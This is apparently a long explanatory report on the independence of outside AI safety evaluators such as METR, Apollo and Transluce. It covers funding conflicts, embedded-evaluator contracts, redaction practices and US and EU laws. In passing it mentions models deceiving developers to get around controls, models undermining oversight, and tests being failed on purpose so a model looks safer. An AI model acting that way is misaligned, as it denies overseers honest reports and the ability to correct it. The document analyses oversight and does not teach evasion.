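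Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* recounts a more detailed accusation by the writer Kevin Bass, whose post drew nearly 5 million views. Bass claimed the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund two philanthropic organizations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos did not verify the claim. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares had not literally gone to the organization, and Moskovitz said they were entirely in a foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Neither organization appears on METR's public donor list, though the list is incomplete.

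But readers can confirm part of Sacks's point without relying on Bass. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had taken part. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organizations among its sources of support. Its staff also includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

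An investment can give a donor a large interest in an evaluation's result, even if the donor never profits personally. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth more than $7 billion in May 2026. If a harsh report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $70 million, roughly as much as METR raised from all its donors in six months. But this would bias METR's findings only if a donor cared more about the shares than about the risk, and METR knew this and feared losing the money. Nobody has published evidence that this happened.

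METR's disagreements with Anthropic are evidence of its independence, but some are stronger evidence than others. Bass argues that frightening stories about AI raise Anthropic's value. If so, a donor with Anthropic shares might be happy for METR to say that the company's models are speeding up research faster than it admits. The same donor would have less reason to welcome news that Anthropic's defences are weak, so a finding of that kind is better evidence that METR is independent of Anthropic's investors. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced such a finding in March 2026, after one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

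The ties Sacks criticizes are real, and some remain despite METR's answer. METR's dependence on access seems the more serious problem, because METR has described how that dependence changed its decisions.

### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

The research nonprofit Epoch AI was late to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, its set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but revealed the funding only around December 20, when OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved only about 2%.

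OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about its role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around o3's launch, and admitted that it should have fought harder to tell its contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

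In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, and it scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested a different version with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But people who read the first result without knowing who had paid for the test, or who had seen the answers, couldn't judge how much those facts mattered.

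FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so nobody's safety depended on the score. But a developer that could see the questions in a test for dangerous abilities might train its model to fail them, which would make the model appear safer. Readers of any benchmark result should ask who owned the questions as well as who paid for them.

Epoch AI now publishes the dates and amounts of donations of $70,000 or more. *Funders* lists a $22.7 million donation from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI, so the list makes it easy to notice that the two watchdogs share a funder.

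### Would disclosure solve the problem?

Disclosure takes little effort, and without it outsiders can't investigate a conflict of interest. But it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view told them what to guess. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was too high.

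When the researchers told the guessers that their adviser gained from a high guess, the advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount the advice, or felt that the warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers did discount it, but not enough, so they did worse than guessers who hadn't been told about the conflict.

Disclosing their ties may not make METR or Apollo exaggerate, because an evaluator with a reputation to keep has more to lose than a stranger advising someone about coins. But if METR discloses that its staff have friends at a developer, its readers, like the guessers, can't tell whether to discount what they are told by 2% or 50%. METR's account of how its need for good relations shaped the *Frontier Risk Report* is more useful, because readers can tell which kinds of finding it was reluctant to publish.

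The questions in the AEF-1 standard make disclosure more systematic. Because of them, readers know how little time SecureBio had to test Astra. But evaluators can ignore the standard, and even those that follow it can accept a poor arrangement as long as they report it.

Evaluators also helped write the rules. METR says in its *Careers* that it contributed to AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists people from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and Transluce as confirmed speakers at the Forum's launch, which included a new standard for independent evaluations. Evaluators know the work best, but they have little reason to write a standard that forbids free tokens or other benefits they rely on.

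### The open letter on embedded evaluators

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

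Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the second condition, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. However, the letter would not stop Anthropic from paying Accenture to evaluate it, provided the payment did not depend on the findings.

A ban on payments that depend on findings is hard to enforce. A developer might pay an evaluator the full fee for a harsh report and then hire someone else next time. Unless the developer explained the switch, nobody could prove that the report had caused it.

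METR seems to meet all three conditions, yet it acknowledges that its need for good relations affected its decisions. The conditions also don't cover donors' investments, friendships or future jobs. They work well as a minimum, as the signatories intended. A reader can use them to rule out an arrangement like Accenture's, but an evaluator that meets them may still have reason to go easy on the developer.

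### Taking the payment out of the developer's hands

Anthropic agrees that its arrangement with Accenture shouldn't be permanent, and thinks funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Koivula and Tlaie have proposed a pooled fund. Each large developer would pay in a small share of what it invests in general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

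This resembles the central payment in Gujarat. Even $10 million could pay for at least one AAL-3 audit a year at AVERI's estimated prices. The hard part is getting developers to give up control. If contributions are voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report. If the companies help run the fund, they might collectively favour lenient evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie would let companies and civil society groups advise on the fund's rules, so it matters a great deal who runs it.

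A fund could also copy the back-checks by paying a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. Random assignment would be harder. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world, and they have different skills. A fully random choice could send biologists to test a model's hacking abilities. But the fund could choose at random among the evaluators qualified for each job, so none would need to please the developer to get work.

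Government funding would protect evaluators from losing clients but expose them to political pressure. A government that wants AI investment may prefer reassurance, and one that wants to look tough on AI may prefer warnings. Freedman wants governments to license private evaluators, because without oversight they could become dependent on developers' money and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has promoted this idea to lawmakers and also funds AVERI, so it has its own interest in the growth of the market for evaluators. Several sources of money would probably be safer than one, since an evaluator could lose any one of them and keep operating.

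### Jobs, rotation and access

A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining a developer for, say, a year after assessing it. This should weaken the temptation that Cornaggia and colleagues found among credit analysts, but it could also shrink the supply of evaluators. Developers already offer the same people very high salaries, and METR has to offer competitive base pay. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies before.

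A narrower rule would have fewer drawbacks. Evaluators could bar staff from assessing a company if they recently worked there, own its shares or are applying for a job there, but let them work on other companies. Under its conflict of interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias, which may be the best a small organization can do.

Koivula and Tlaie also want developers to change evaluators after a set period, as listed companies in Britain must do with their auditors. But in the October 2026 negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a rule that would protect trade secrets by preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, Reuters reports. If the rule covered whole organizations, a small evaluator might have to depend on a single developer. Applying it only to individual staff would protect the secrets almost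 as well and let the organization work with other developers.

None of these remedies would stop a developer from withdrawing access after a bad report. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The more METR learns through this access, the more it would lose if Anthropic ended it. A developer could reduce an evaluator's fear of losing access by guaranteeing it for a fixed period and agreeing to end it early only for reasons unrelated to the findings, such as a security breach.

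## Checking who set the scope and who could change the text

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the six weeks its staff will spend there from early December 2026, but that doesn't make it independent of OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, decides which models and tests they can see, and receives the report before publication.

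Evaluators also have to consider whether a developer will invite them back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that even an unpaid auditor can wonder whether an unfavourable report will make its business "dry up". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Where a developer can influence an assessment

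A developer's influence begins when it picks the evaluator, and it may also pick which of the evaluator's staff take part. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds, but readers usually can't tell whether a company has used them to exclude someone it finds inconvenient.

An evaluator that reviews a developer's document is limited to what the document covers, so the developer can shape the question. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so METR's review of it didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR explained this in a footnote, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

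The developer also supplies most of the data. An evaluator can ask for more, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did when they noticed gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, but it can't ask for a record it doesn't know exists.

The developer may have the right to redact parts of the evaluator's report or to approve the whole text. A right to block reports affects readers differently from a right to change them. In the earlier worked example, the evaluator reassured people about 40% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, so a reassurance lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 20% to 10%. If the developer blocks some warnings and changes nothing else, readers miss those warnings, but the chance of danger after a reassurance is still 10%.

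If the developer instead edits the reports and turns a third of the warnings into reassurances, the evaluator will appear to reassure people about 60% of dangerous models and 93% of harmless ones. A reassuring report then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 14%, and readers can't tell which reports the developer changed.

Finally, a developer may be able to withdraw. If nobody has announced the assessment, the public may never learn that it began.

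Readers will find it hardest to notice what the developer withheld at the start. An evaluator can report that a company removed a paragraph the evaluator wrote, but it usually can't describe records that nobody showed it. Transluce has partly solved this by publishing a list of the extra access it asked for and saying which requests OpenAI refused.

### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, about AI agents that companies use internally, shows how several of these powers work in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private information METR could disclose, and METR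 wrote the public report after that.

No company had the right to approve that public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but only to give them notice. After hearing their comments, it made minor corrections and added some information.

Until a company approved the release of its private information, however, it could leave without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. If one with very poor monitoring did, the report could be accurate about the four that stayed and still make the industry look safer than it was.

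The right to leave can also influence a report even if no company uses it. METR had spent weeks on each company's information and would have lost some of it if that company had left, so it had a reason to keep all four comfortable. METR doesn't say that anyone threatened to leave, but it says its need for good relationships influenced its decision to offer this right and its reluctance to challenge redactions, make some unflattering claims or invite comparisons between companies. METR may therefore have had criticisms that it left out of the report.

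A commenter on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was a fair description in the spring of 2026. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised to give evaluators access, and losing METR would have embarrassed either company.

### The pledges and the dispute over publication

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day and promised "employee-like access". OpenAI added a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies signed the White House accord that month, which didn't specify how outside reviews should work.

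Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted so much access. Tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and an outsider can't learn about these from a copy of the model.

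The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in their pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One said the companies had also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators work. Reuters saw an example of a contract that developers already use with some evaluators, which can stop the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

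Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

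Reuters' sources were anonymous, and evaluators would have had a reason to publicize the companies' demands during the talks. The terms the companies later agreed to are better evidence of what they would accept.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six METR researchers would have about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the technical design of its models.

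Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. METR has to keep the team's work secret even from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

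These terms belong to the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question, see only what Anthropic chooses to show them, and need its approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same redactions as the highest tier and with the same right to complain about them. Two reports by "outside evaluators at Anthropic" could therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

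SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to make a good impression, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It may well be frank anyway, but a favourable review from it would be weaker evidence than an equally favourable one from METR.

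Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. An important difference is that Anthropic itself invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's terms with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four evaluators have different jobs:

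- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or over later models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. OpenAI also hopes to agree on a second METR project, about its monitoring.
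- Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI admits in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The project covers only one run, the largest, though METR sets its own priorities within it. Choosing the largest run is a simple rule that makes it harder to pick a flattering case, so the limit looks better than if OpenAI had given no reason for its choice. Still, a clean result would be little evidence about OpenAI's other runs.

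Apollo and Transluce have more detailed published terms, which the table compares with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with a few exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold data for technical, security or trade-secret reasons | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
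| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Trade secrets and other non-public information |
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo publishes its own conclusions | Transluce controls the report but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Right to say that something was cut | Yes, and METR can publicly dispute the cut | Yes, and Apollo can explain how the cut affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
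| Use of staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can't withhold data from Apollo simply because it looks bad. The promise is valuable, but outsiders would struggle to enforce it, since a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing record could often find a security reason for withholding it.

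Transluce's rule about internal-only models can keep some of the most important information from the public. Its staff may see at least one such model, which OpenAI could already be using for research. If they find that it deceives people, they can tell the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive the unredacted report, but they can't tell the public. The published version is therefore best read as an assessment of the released models.

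Apollo's rule on interviews, which OpenAI calls attestation, has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be wrong or repeat a rumour. But it gives OpenAI a say over the very evidence that might contradict its official account. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers should take such a refusal seriously, although they won't know what the employee said.

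Many researchers complained that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

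Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had given each evaluator different terms. Using different terms seems easier to defend, since someone who studies a training run needs different records from someone who reviews a set of tests. thezvi noticed a bigger gap: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, so readers still have little except OpenAI's word on this. In the same post, thezvi welcomes the projects, particularly since nobody forced OpenAI to start them.

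By December 4, Apollo was complaining about the limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the conditions of its work, so readers know about the limits before Apollo has published either of its two planned reports.

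### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was negotiating with evaluators, it fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that at least two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator relies on employees to explain the records and mention what they omit, so it matters whether employees think it is safe to talk.

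OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its first statement, reproduced from the Wall Street Journal in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures". On October 9 it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it never fires people for raising concerns.

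The researchers gave a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning about OpenAI's declining ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang said the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

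Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have shared something he wasn't allowed to. OpenAI could also have applied a vague rule more strictly to people who had criticised the company. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that fear, though the agreement was narrower than METR had wanted.

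Whoever is right, the dismissals could make interviews less informative. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe. In a post on X that CNBC quotes, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. A nervous employee might well give up. So if an evaluator at OpenAI reports that no employee raised a serious concern, that is only weak evidence that nobody had one.

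### The developers' case for redaction

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. A report that explains exactly how to get past a company's monitors could help an attacker before the company fixes the problem. Details of a company's training methods and computing power use are valuable to competitors, some of which may use the same evaluators. Technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information, so AI developers aren't unusual in wanting this.

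A company may also show evaluators more if it can control what becomes public. If METR could publish anything it saw, Anthropic might give it much less than employee-level access. This argument clearly has some merit, but it doesn't follow that evaluators must give up editorial independence to get access. METR wrote that its Frontier Risk Report involved both more private information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations.

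The argument for redaction is weakest when the secret is also evidence of danger. Competitors would want to know exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the same information would help the public judge whether the company has crossed one of its own thresholds. Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn report on that question may have protected a real secret, but they also kept readers from checking a disagreement between the company and its evaluator.

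One compromise is to show the full report to someone who doesn't work for the company's managers, as Transluce will do with the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can see whether the redactions are reasonable and can press OpenAI to act on the findings. But it belongs to the foundation's board, so readers have to trust OpenAI's governance. Readers would have better evidence if an outside body read the full text and told the public whether the redactions were fair.

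### How to read a redaction statement

Some outside reports include a redaction statement, a short note about what the developer removed. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from the participating companies. This covers only redacted information that bears on METR's conclusions, so it doesn't guarantee that nothing important is missing from the report.

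| Words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "Except where explicitly noted" | METR may mention important redactions elsewhere in the report, so readers have to look for them. |
| "Redacted" | The statement doesn't cover records that a company never provided or claims that METR decided not to make. |
| "Important" | METR judged this itself. It let companies remove interesting details that supported its main claims without always saying so. |
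| "To our conclusions" | METR's conclusions were about risk. A company could have removed something embarrassing that didn't affect them. |
| "Participating companies" | A company that left early isn't included. |

To its credit, METR explains most of these limits in the same report. Without that explanation, readers would be much more likely to misunderstand the sentence.

Readers should also distinguish redactions that affect the evaluator's conclusion from those that affect readers' ability to check it. An evaluator has normally seen the information before the developer removes it, so it can honestly say that its conclusion hasn't changed even if the best evidence is missing. Transluce's agreement lets it say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain how restrictions affect readers' ability to judge its findings, which is more useful.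 When much of the evidence is missing, it is sensible to treat the conclusion as an informed expert's opinion that readers can't fully check.

A developer may have removed text from a report even if the report has no redaction statement. The evaluator may have had no right to mention the removal, or may not have thought to. A published agreement can help by showing whether the evaluator was free to object. For example, if METR publishes a review from its work at Anthropic and doesn't complain about the redactions, readers know that it could have done so. They can infer almost nothing from the same silence if an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish.

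The most helpful statement would say who read the draft, what kind of information they removed and roughly how much, how the text changed, and whether the evaluator objected. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had already reviewed an earlier version, and it explained the main differences between its two reviews in an appendix.

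Redaction statements rarely cover changes of tone. METR and Redwood Research did disclose that they adjusted the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. A developer that can't remove a finding may still persuade an evaluator to call it "notable" instead of "alarming". Readers can partly protect themselves by giving more weight to what the evaluator says happened, and how often, than to its adjectives.

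## Checking what the law makes developers and auditors answer for

Developers invited most of their outside evaluators and negotiated the terms, so they can end these arrangements more easily than they can opt out of a law. A law can make a company's own statements more believable by punishing false ones. It can also require a company that drops its auditor to hire another.

In the earlier worked example, the developer called 80% of dangerous models low-risk, sometimes by mistake and sometimes to play down the danger. If the two reasons are equally common and a law deters every deliberate falsehood, the developer would call only 40% of dangerous models low-risk. Its low-risk rating would then lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 9%, rather than to 17%. If the developer expects nobody to enforce the law, the figure stays at 17%.

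### What California requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law to target the largest AI models directly, according to the law firm Steptoe. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. They don't have to use outside evaluators, although Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals would have required third-party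 audits.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore mislead people about bias in its models without breaking this law.

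Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers launch posts as well as system cards, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In February 2026, Anthropic rated a risk as "very low" without knowing that some of its bioweapon filters were off. If California challenged that rating, Anthropic could plead good faith, and the case would probably depend on whether it should have checked the filters.

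Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while revising the bill. Anthropic made $1 million in sales about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A company may worry more about a lawsuit exposing its internal records.

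The threat of a lawsuit also deters some false claims more than others. If a company says it ran a test that it never ran, the state can prove it. It would be much harder to prove that a "low" rating was false, because the rating is a judgement. The law is therefore a good reason to trust a developer's specific factual statements more, but not its judgements. Watchdogs face no equivalent ban. METR and campaign groups are constrained mainly by their reputations and by ordinary laws such as defamation.

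SB 53 also makes redactions easier to interpret. A company can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

The public learns much less about models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from these models, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of these incidents without naming the companies.

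Many worrying events may not count as critical incidents. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the attack fits that description. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there is still no settled definition of a "critical" incident.

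SB 53 also bans retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR, probably couldn't rely on this protection for those conversations.

### New York and the European Union

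New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have to publish a report with each new frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The law firm Davis Polk says the act bans misleading statements about safety frameworks, with the same good-faith exemption as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that lawmakers have already cut both maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

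The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can demand documents and test the models itself. It can fine a company that breaks these rules or gives it misleading information up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's spring 2026 sales rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1.4 billion. The enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the training company Enterprise DNA (2026).

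Companies can show they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only when necessary to deal with the risks, so officials see much more than the public does. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

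### What a listed company owes its investors

Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, took on further duties when they listed their shares in 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if the documents for its share offering contained an important false statement or a misleading omission. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue over later public statements under Rule 10b-5, but then they have to prove intent or recklessness.

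These laws can cover some judgements as well as facts. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in an offering document isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. A company that told investors its models were low-risk without mentioning that it had stopped testing them could be liable.

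Securities suits also involve much larger sums than California's fines. If a company is worth $900 billion, a 1% fall in its share price costs investors $9 billion, and they could try to recover some of that. But securities law protects investors, not the public, so a false safety claim that didn't affect the share price would give investors little to sue over.

### Which laws require an outside auditor

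Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and report on whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to the news service MLex (2026).

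California enacted two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. Under *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Companies can pay these organizations at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An early draft would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if a state-approved body had certified their models, which would have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

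Under California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law will have to register with the state from January 2029. Auditors can't seek a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit.

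The most ambitious scheme is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of review. In one, developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

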